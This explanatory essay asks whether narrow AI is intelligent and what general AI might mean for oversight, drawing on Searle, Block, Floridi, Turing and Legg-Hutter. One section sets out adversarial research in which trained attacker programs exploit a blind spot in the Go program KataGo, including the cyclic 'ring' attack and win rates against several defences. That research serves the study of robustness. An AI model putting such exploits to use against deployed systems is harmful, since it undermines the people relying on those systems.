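# Narrow AI, general AI and the limits of foresight: is narrow AI intelligent, could the effects of general AI be anticipated, and what should people oversee meanwhile?

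## What do "narrow", "general" and "transformative" AI mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading an X-ray. The term also refers to the machines themselves, which most writers sort by the range of tasks they can do. Narrow AI handles one task or a few related ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle nearly everything a human mind can. People disagree about whether any existing system is AGI, and much of the disagreement is over what the term means.

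A common view holds that narrow AI is not real intelligence, that general AI (AGI) would change society in ways nobody can anticipate, and that people must therefore keep oversight of AI while it is still narrow. *In order to prepare for the impact of AI*, an opinion piece that the World Economic Forum put on its website in 2018, is typical, though its author does not commit himself to the whole view. Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote that narrow AI works in only one or a few domains at a time and so "remains under human control", while AGI could outpace human thought and has no obvious upper limit. He concluded that people should act now, because nobody can do this job at the last minute.

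He does not claim there that narrow systems lack real intelligence or that the effects of AGI are unforeseeable. He puts odds on one of those effects, saying that a catastrophe over the coming century could be as likely as one in a hundred, or even one in ten, against roughly one in 5,000 for a collision with a large asteroid. These odds are his rough judgement, based on the pace of research and the worry among experts. The other two parts of the view are easy to find elsewhere. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) holds that every existing AI system is narrow, that chatbots have neither understanding nor knowledge, and that AI is a tool for societies to govern. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) expected advanced AI and molecular manufacturing to dissolve wage labour and global markets, and wrote that "we don't know" what would replace them.

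### Five terms

- Narrow AI is a system that its makers built or trained for one task or a small set of related tasks.
- AGI is a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can.
- Human-level AI matches people across a stated range of tasks. The term means little until someone names the range and the people.
- Superintelligence is a system far better than any person at nearly all cognitive tasks.
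- Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever its inner workings.

Some definitions of AGI are much stricter than others. Baum requires only that a system reason across a wide range of domains, so that it could replicate "many" human intellectual skills. Wikipedia's 2016 definition required that it be able to perform "any" intellectual task that a human being can. A chatbot that drafts contracts and solves equations might meet Baum's definition, but it would fail Wikipedia's if there were even one such task it couldn't do. So two people can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

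Human-level AI has the same problem in a milder form. One well-known version, "high-level machine intelligence", means a system that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. The bar would be much higher if the comparison were with the best specialist in each profession. Some writers also treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Marine Corps University's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* uses both names for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. A machine as good as a competent accountant, lawyer and chemist may be much easier to reason about than one that outclasses all of them, and using a single name for both hides that difference.

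The odd one out is transformative AI, since it is a term for consequences. It comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and wanted a word for the size of the impact that left aside whether machines could be conscious. He defined it twice. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In more detail, it is AI that meets at least one of these tests:

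- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

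Coefficient Giving stressed in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that the term refers to something much larger than what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

Under these definitions, an AI system can be both narrow and transformative. Karnofsky imagines systems that speed up one highly important area of science but are limited everywhere else. If that area were the design of new materials, for example, such systems could bring about a new industrial revolution.

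Conversely, a system could be general but slow to spread. Karnofsky says that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, which leaves room for this case. His rough definition concerns what happens to the world, while his test about jobs and wages concerns what a system could do if employers used it. A system might be able to do most paid work at a competitive price in a country where hospitals, courts and ministries need thirty years to change their licences, contracts and habits. It would pass the test about jobs on the day it existed, but the transition would arrive decades later, or in some sectors never.

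### Two meanings of "strong AI"

Many texts use "weak" and "strong" AI as synonyms for narrow and general AI. The philosopher John Searle meant something else by them. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) he gave the name "strong AI" to the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind". "Weak AI" was his name for the modest claim that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because they let researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Both are positions in philosophy, and neither has anything to do with how many tasks a machine can do. (Searle rejected the strong one.)

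Engineers who say "strong AI" usually mean AI that can do many kinds of task, while Searle meant the claim that a suitably programmed computer really understands. AI can fit one sense without fitting the other. A program that truly understood one kind of story, and could do nothing else, would prove strong AI true in Searle's sense, though an engineer would call it narrow. If a machine did every office job in the country without understanding anything, the engineer would call it general, but Searle would say it had no mind.

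Mixing the senses of these terms can settle an argument by definition. Rehak describes AGI, "sometimes called strong AI", as having consciousness, motivation and emotions in addition to abstract thinking. On that definition, no record of success at tasks, however long, could show that a system is general, which makes it much easier to defend the claim that all current systems are narrow. He also argues from tasks, saying that a program that runs the cooling in a data centre cannot put together a music playlist. That is a fair point about the cooling program, but it does not by itself apply to language models, which he puts in the same category.

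The term AGI arose partly from this confusion. The researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 wanted machines to rival human intelligence, as Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020) recounts, but after decades of uneven progress many of their successors turned to specific problems. By about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on that original goal and needed a title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas, and his former employee Shane Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence".

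The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel avoided that phrase because Searle had given it another meaning, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed unfair to machines like Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. He liked that "artificial general intelligence" recalled the "g factor", or general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. He was less happy with the word "general", since every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

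Goertzel learned only later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997. From the beginning, the term described what a system can do. Gubrud used it for systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any part of an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

### Training, agents and benchmarks

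A typical narrow system learns from examples that people have labelled. To build one that recognises cats, the example in LSE Business Review's *Friend or foe* (2018), developers collect a large set of photographs and have people mark which ones show a cat. The system is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. For each photograph, the network calculates the probability that it shows a cat. A training program compares this probability with the label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process many thousands of times. The developers then test the network on photographs not used in training. It will do well so long as these resemble the training photographs. Researchers call a mismatch between training cases and later cases distribution shift, and it is a common reason why systems that do well in the laboratory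 perform poorly in use. Some narrow systems don't need labels. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

A large language model is first trained on a task that also looks narrow, which is to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. The text already contains the answer, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train the model on enormous quantities of writing by adjusting its weights in the same way. To write a reply, as Rehak explains, the model finds a very likely next word after the user's prompt, adds it to the prompt and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Developers then train the model further by giving it instructions paired with good answers and by rewarding replies that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests. This later stage affects how narrow we should judge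 the model to be, because it rewards the model for getting things right as well as for resembling its source texts. In 2018 LSE Business Review contrasted AGI with systems that people must train by hand on curated data. Language models no longer fit that description of narrow AI, because their first stage of training uses unlabelled text.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. Developers usually make one by putting a language model in a loop. The model writes a request, for instance to search the web or run code. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that there is no agreed definition. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the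 model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuit of goals, and coherence over time.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. One rule in Lassiter and Bent's survey is for agents that have to find their way to a target. A trial in which the agent never arrives scores 0. A trial in which it does arrive scores

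$$s = \frac{d}{p}$$

where d is the length of the shortest path and p is the length of the path the agent took. The agent's result on the benchmark is the average of s over all trials. An agent that walks 20 metres where 10 would have done gets 0.5 for that trial. One that gives up a metre short gets nothing. Somebody chose to penalise detours and to give no credit for near misses, and a different choice could rank the same agents in a different order.

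### What joins the three claims

Each of the three claims can be true without the others, though in conversation people tend to make them together and present the last as following from the first two. Someone may think a chess computer is truly intelligent about chess and still want a person in charge of it. An engineer may want oversight because she can foresee exactly what will go wrong.

One argument that general AI is unforeseeable starts from the claim that narrow AI is not really intelligent. General AI would then be the first machine with real intelligence, so decades of experience with spam filters and chess programs would be no guide to it. This assumes that real intelligence differs in kind from skill at tasks, and that it determines how a machine affects society. Karnofsky gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. He argues that systems with no human-like consciousness, and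 without many human abilities, could still remake an economy. If he is right, knowing whether a machine is truly intelligent helps a forecaster rather little.

Inferring that AI is "under human control" because it is "not really intelligent" is a separate step. Baum moves from few domains to control in a single sentence, and Rehak moves from the absence of intentions to the status of a tool. Both inferences require the premise that a machine without breadth or intentions will remain subject to human oversight, meaning that a person can understand, check, override or stop it. Rehak's own example counts against this premise. He mentions the high-frequency trading crashes of 2012 to show that surprising behaviour can come from complexity or error without any intention behind it. But the software's lack of intentions did not keep it under control either. His argument is a good one for holding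 firms responsible for what they deploy, but whether they can halt it in time is a separate question that has to be settled by evidence.

The last step, from "unforeseeable" to "oversee it while it is narrow", needs the most support. It requires a value judgement, since a change that nobody can foresee might turn out to be good, and people have to decide how much risk they will accept to find out. It also requires some reason to think that overseeing narrow systems will prepare anyone for general ones, and enough time to do it. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, thinks there is plenty of time, because AI has developed gradually and people can build in fail-safes as they go. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* replies that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the trouble comes. Its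 example is an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, which nobody would wait until 2068 to deal with. Gradual progress therefore leaves enough time only if the fail-safes take less time to build than the machines do.

Gradual progress also makes it unclear when a policy meant to apply while AI is narrow should end. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expects a messy run of small improvements that blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. If that happens, the policy's supporters would have to mark its end with something measurable, such as a set of tasks or a degree of autonomy.

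The second claim can also undermine the third if it is too strong. If nobody could anticipate anything about a society with AGI, nobody would have grounds for choosing one precaution over another, or for thinking that precautions help. Baum's case for acting early avoids this problem because it rests on a rough forecast of the chance of catastrophe. To be useful, the second claim must therefore be limited to certain effects, and whoever makes it has to say which ones. Gubrud's "We don't know" was limited in this way. He had no firm answer about what would follow global capitalism, though he named chaos and a partial return to imperialism as possibilities. But he argued at length that rivals with roughly equal technology would be drawn into an arms race, with an advantage for whoever struck first.

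## Is skill at one task intelligence?

People who deny that narrow AI is intelligent accept that a chess program can play well, but they think this isn't enough, because the program understands nothing or produces its moves in the wrong way. Those who consider it intelligent think intelligence at chess is mostly the ability to play well against any opponent, and that a machine can have this ability without having the rest.

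### The Chinese room

The best-known denial is the thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs*, where Searle imagines doing a computer's job by hand. His target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, a program of this kind could answer that he hadn't eaten it, though the story never mentioned this. Supporters of strong AI took such answers as a sign that the computer understood the story. Searle tests that claim as follows:

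1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is meaningless squiggles.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the earlier ones purely by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Without his knowledge, the people outside call these batches a script, a story and some questions. They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".
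5. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he has done everything the computer does, he concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

The usual objection, the systems reply, grants that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does, meaning the man together with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics say that a subsystem inside the man would understand it. Searle replies that this subsystem has only symbols and rules, with no idea that the stories are about restaurants, and that the same reasoning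 would credit the man's stomach with understanding, since one can describe digestion as information processing too.

The weak point is the step from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing in him does". People have no insight into much of what goes on in their heads, and someone who had memorised a program able to discuss any story in Chinese would be carrying out a vast process that he could follow only one small step at a time. Searle says the systems reply assumes what it should prove, but its defenders can say the same of his argument, because he lets the man's own view decide whether anything in him understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer doesn't produce real understanding, from a broader one, that human minds are not computational systems at all. Even if the argument works, only the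 narrow conclusion matters for chess programs.

### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could talk sensibly about anything for an hour and yet be stupid. A large team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and stores in the machine those in which one party's replies all make sense. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

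Such a list would be absurdly long. Block considers an estimate on which an hour's talk takes about 100 sentences, each of them one of roughly $10^{15}$ meaningful possibilities:

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

This is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That seems right, but his argument has limited force against real machines. Because the number is so large, a real machine that talked sensibly on any subject for an hour would almost certainly be doing more than looking up stored replies. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid such explosions in the number of possibilities. Block answers that anyone who adds this condition to the definition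 has conceded his main point, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply that disagrees with Block, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the nature of its processing.

Block's position is milder than Searle's. He thinks an intelligent machine is possible, and that people would probably build it by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems, in which case its intelligence would be its own. He objects to treating borrowed performance as evidence of intelligence. In his example, Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant.

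### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, gives machines much more credit for what they do. He writes that language models do not think, reason or understand, but that by working statistically on the form of texts they can do things people do by grasping meaning. He concludes that engineers have separated acting successfully from being intelligent. Unlike a sea wave, which also changes things, an artificial agent in Floridi's sense can learn to change them differently or better.

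In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), he compared AI to a dishwasher. A visitor can't tell from clean dishes whether a person or a machine washed them, though the two work in quite different ways. He also described a million-piece jigsaw on a transparent screen. A viewer on one side sees a painting emerge and assumes that whoever is placing the pieces knows what they depict. The machine on the other side has only blank pieces, which it fits together by shape.

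The dishwasher example shows that different processes can produce equal results, but not whether a particular machine's process is intelligent. Floridi's jigsaw analogy assumes the answer by making the pieces blank. His opponents want to know whether training on text or games builds something like the picture inside a network. His evidence from failures is also dated. In January 2023 ChatGPT gave a foolish answer when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, but he noted that developers were already fixing such errors.

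Critics have disputed both halves of his formula. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* denies that these systems lack intelligence and doubts that they are agents. Wong (2025) objects that Floridi, like many others, assumes without argument that artificial systems can act. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) treats agency as central to how intelligence develops, in nature and in machines, which makes it seem less likely that the two can be cleanly separated. Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has a point of view or can bear moral responsibility.

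In policy advice published in 2023, Chatham House, a London think tank, stated flatly that AI "is not actually intelligent". It based this mostly on failures in use. It said that AI systems can't yet cope with ambiguity and anomalies, understand how concepts relate, adapt to new information, tell truth from untruth or weigh things that aren't expressed as numbers, and that success at chess, Go or protein design doesn't prove they can succeed in the physical world. Later events can overturn these claims because they are about ability. For example, Chatham House noted that companies had yet to deploy autonomous vehicles at scale, but driverless taxis have since become an ordinary paid service in several American cities. Better performance wouldn't refute Searle's argument, because he allowed the program in the room to be as good as anyone likes.

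### Judging by performance

Alan Turing made the classic case for the other side in his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. According to Block, Turing wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people and machines alike.

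Turing's best argument was that it is fair to judge machines as we judge people. Nobody has direct access to anyone else's thoughts, and people credit one another with minds because of what others say and do. Turing called this a polite convention and saw no good reason to withhold it from a machine that did as well. He accepted that a machine could fail his test and still be intelligent, since it might think differently from us.

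One problem with the test is that judges are easy to fool. Block recounts that Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist of the 1960s needed only about 200 lines of code. The program looked for keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might produce the question "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A long test with a suspicious judge would expose the program quickly, which suggests that the problem is weak tests more than Turing's principle.

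A chess program can't pass Turing's test because it can't hold a conversation. Calling it intelligent requires accepting that intelligence comes in kinds and degrees. Floridi, who is skeptical of machine intelligence, counts more than twenty definitions, including musical, social and mathematical intelligence. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency as a profile of several abilities, much as Lassiter and Bent do, and intelligence could be described the same way. A chess engine would score very high on one ability and close to zero on most others.

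Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English fully, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all. But in *Minds, brains, and programs* he says that a computer's understanding, like that of his car or his adding machine, "is zero". He also sees that talk of degrees can lead to claims like that of the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thinks a theory with this result no longer distinguishes minds from everything else.

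The view that intelligence comes in degrees needs a lower limit, and the most natural one is flexibility. A thermostat has one response to one measurement, while a chess engine finds good moves in positions no one has reached before, and that looks like a real difference. But flexibility within a fixed game is still a modest achievement. The AI researcher François Chollet would call it skill and reserve "intelligence" for how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

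### The AI effect

Defenders of machine intelligence often complain that critics think a task needs intelligence until a machine does it, then say it was only calculation. The defenders call this the AI effect, and they like to quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

People who think less of a task once a machine can do it could be prejudiced, or they could be learning something about the task. Chess is the best case for deciding, because at least one prominent writer made a prediction beforehand. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that only a program with general intelligence, able to do much besides play chess, would beat everyone at the game. But in 1997 a machine that could do nothing else beat the world champion, which showed that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence. It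 was then reasonable to treat skill at chess as weaker evidence of a versatile mind. Floridi draws a similar but broader lesson when he says that the present age has found out how much machines can do by form alone.

The evidence didn't justify the further claim that chess takes no intelligence at all. Few people say this of human grandmasters. It may be fair to judge programs and people differently, since a person who plays superb chess has usually relied on abilities that help elsewhere. But a critic who does so should acknowledge that they are praising the grandmaster for those other abilities.

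A simple way to check sceptics for prejudice is to ask them beforehand what a machine would have to do, and by what means, to count as intelligent. Searle passes, since he said in 1980 that no program would ever count, however well it performed. Block also passes, because he objects only to certain ways of producing an answer. Sceptics who rely on a list of failures are more likely to fail the check. If engineers fix every failure on the list and these sceptics still deny that the machine is intelligent, the list was never their reason. The check has become more useful since some researchers claimed in 2026 that language models already have general intelligence.

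### A calculator, a chess computer and a protein model

Two of these criteria, Searle's and Turing's, give the same result for every narrow system, while the others distinguish among them. Searle would say that a pocket calculator, Deep Blue, AlphaFold and KataGo all understand nothing. None of the four could last a minute in Turing's test, but Turing wouldn't take that as proof that they lack intelligence.

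A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, and it works out its answers rather than retrieving them from a lookup table, but hardly anyone calls it intelligent. Block can explain this by saying that its processing is too poor. Someone who thinks intelligence comes in degrees can say that it follows one fixed procedure and never has to choose. It isn't an agent in Floridi's sense either, because it can't learn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a stricter position, on which a computer only seems to calculate. This position is consistent but seems implausible, because if a machine that always gives the right sum isn't adding, it is hard to say what adding is. So it seems that at least some mental words can apply to a device with no mind.

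**Deep Blue**, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, is a mixed case for Block. Its opening moves came from a library that grandmasters had helped to prepare, and while using it Deep Blue was in much the same position as Jones. After that, it searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its makers had tuned with expert help. Nobody had thought of the resulting moves beforehand. On the view that intelligence comes in degrees, Deep Blue had a good deal of it, but only at chess. Chatham House's doubt about transfer also applies, since Deep Blue couldn't have played draughts.

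**AlphaFold** is harder to dismiss. Google DeepMind's program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 its second version entered a contest to predict structures that laboratories had found but not yet published, so it couldn't have looked up the answers. Many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. By Block's standard, the programmers' intelligence can't account for these predictions, because no programmer knew the shapes. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out, but human experts also learn from other people's results. Chatham House is right that success with proteins doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, though AlphaFold's success was useful to laboratories and went well beyond a game.

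The word "intelligent" also adds little for people who use AlphaFold. A biologist wants to know how accurate a prediction is, which proteins the program does badly on, and whether its confidence score for each part of a structure is reliable. She can learn all of this without deciding whether the program understands proteins.

### KataGo's blind spot

KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program searches possible continuations before choosing a move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and had access to the network's output for any position, but not to its weights.

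The attacker first succeeded by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. The team then gave KataGo a simple rule about passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a retest. So they trained a new attacker against the repaired program. This one led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

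The cyclic attack, as the team called it, won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the attack still won 72% of 50 games at ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, beat KataGo with the trick, which he learned by studying the attacking program's games. Amateurs beat the attacking program, which is a poor Go player, and people often mix up the two results and say that amateurs beat a superhuman machine. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other people later used the trick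 against several other leading programs.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three stronger defences, and new attackers beat all of them. The defences were later versions of KataGo with much more training on ring positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a different type of neural network.

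| KataGo version | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
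| May 2024, further training | cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences lowered most of the attackers' win rates at deep search and made each win take more computing power. But the attacker that won 81% of its games had used less than 5% of the defender's total computing power. Because the new type of network also lost to ring attacks, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem is self-play, where a program plays only against an opponent that shares its blind spots.

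KataGo's first defeat was arguably unfair. No human champion has had to face an opponent who could play millions of games against a frozen copy of her brain, and if one did, she might have weaknesses too. But this doesn't explain the later defeats. Even after KataGo had many examples of the ring trick to learn from, attackers could beat it again with small changes to the ring's size or the stones inside it. People can grasp the trick from a few games and tell a novice how to avoid it, and the later variants look much the same to them.

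KataGo seems to have lacked the general idea of a ring-shaped group, at least in the versions up to May 2024. In one sense it showed skill without understanding, if understanding means having a concept that still works when the case changes. That kind of understanding comes in degrees, and anyone can test for it. The result doesn't support the claim that KataGo understands nothing, because it would do well on the same test in the many ordinary positions where it outplays professionals. The result also has no bearing on Searle's Chinese room argument, since Searle would have denied that KataGo understood Go even if nobody had ever beaten it.

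### Words, mechanisms and consciousness

Two people can agree on how KataGo plays and how it chooses its moves but disagree about whether to call this a little intelligence or only skill, much as people disagree over the term AGI. Much of the dispute between Floridi and those who believe intelligence comes in degrees is about this choice of word. The choice can still do harm. Chatham House worries that officials who hear "intelligent" will assume a system can do anything a person can, and it cites a centre at Georgetown University that has stopped using the term "AI" and instead describes each product by what it does and who sells it.

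Researchers can investigate whether a system looks up its answers, searches for them or has formed a usable concept. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring on one of them. The activity was similar up to one layer of the network, then differed sharply in a few places in the next. Block's objection depends on how a machine produces its answers, so it has to be made afresh for each machine. It is strong against a machine that recites but has little force against AlphaFold.

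Searle's objection seems to be largely about consciousness, although he states it in terms of intentionality, the way that thoughts are about things. The man in his Chinese room already has every input, output and rule he could need, but he seems to lack the experience of knowing what the symbols mean. A record of wins and losses can't settle this dispute.

### What follows for policy if the denial is right

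The denial supports Rehak's case for holding firms responsible for what they deploy because, as Chatham House says, an AI system can't be accountable or trustworthy the way a person can. Chatham House adds that systems won't acquire ethical judgement as they become more capable, and may cause more trouble because they act more independently. It also wants regulators to give failures more weight than successes. That caution is sensible for a system that helps decide who gets bail, but it is a poor way to forecast, because someone who discounts successes will keep underestimating what the next system can do.

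Even if these systems are not intelligent, they may still be powerful, since, as Karnofsky argued, machines can have huge effects without human-like consciousness. According to Moritz College of Law's lecture announcement, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi would rather people ask what kind of agents these systems are than whether they really think. One useful question is how far a system's success depends on its surroundings. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* explains his view that machines do well where people have arranged the world to suit them, as a dishwasher does inside its closed box. A Go board is a highly controlled setting, yet the Go program KataGo still had a serious weakness that went unnoticed for about three years. A hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic program should therefore pay someone to look for cases in which the program fails badly, however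 good its average score is and whatever the hospital's managers think about whether machines can understand.

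## Is general intelligence different in kind from narrow skill?

KataGo plays superb Go and can do nothing else, while an ordinary person can learn bridge, bookkeeping and Portuguese. Perhaps the person has something that KataGo lacks, and no amount of narrow skill would add up to it. Or perhaps both can adapt to new situations, and the person does so over a far wider range. The answer matters because forecasters would have something to extrapolate if the difference were one of degree.

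### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt to put general intelligence into mathematics is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, the man who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel. They start from an informal definition, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

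- $\pi$ is the agent. It can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons, so long as it chooses actions in response to what has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a job, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
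- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its weighted rewards.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers, and its next value is 58.

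Deep Blue comes out badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three environments exist: two simple games that take 3 and 5 bits to describe, and chess, which takes 20. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and roughly one in a million. Deep Blue gets the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere, so it scores about 0.000001. A crude program that learns to collect 60% of the reward in each simple game, and never wins at chess, scores

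$$\frac{0.6}{8} + \frac{0.6}{32} \approx 0.094$$

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked and acts at random a tenth of the time. On their account, narrow and general systems differ only in their scores, and no point on the scale marks where generality begins. They also judge intelligence without regard to an agent's inner workings, an approach that Searle and Block objected to.

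Because of the weights, an agent earns most of its score in environments that very short programs can describe, which don't include life among other people. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score much higher than some existing learning programs. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, since a program that is short in one language can be longer in another. Changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents, though Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for very capable agents.

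Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for an approximation and acknowledged that a practical test was not straightforward to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection seems fair, because if the real world doesn't favour simple patterns the way the weights do, an agent with a high score might still cope badly in it.

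### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposes to measure intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. He thinks the measure shouldn't reward skill itself, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited practice. His measure applies to a stated range of tasks and accounts for how much the new cases differ from the practice ones. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses the idea roughly as speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure.

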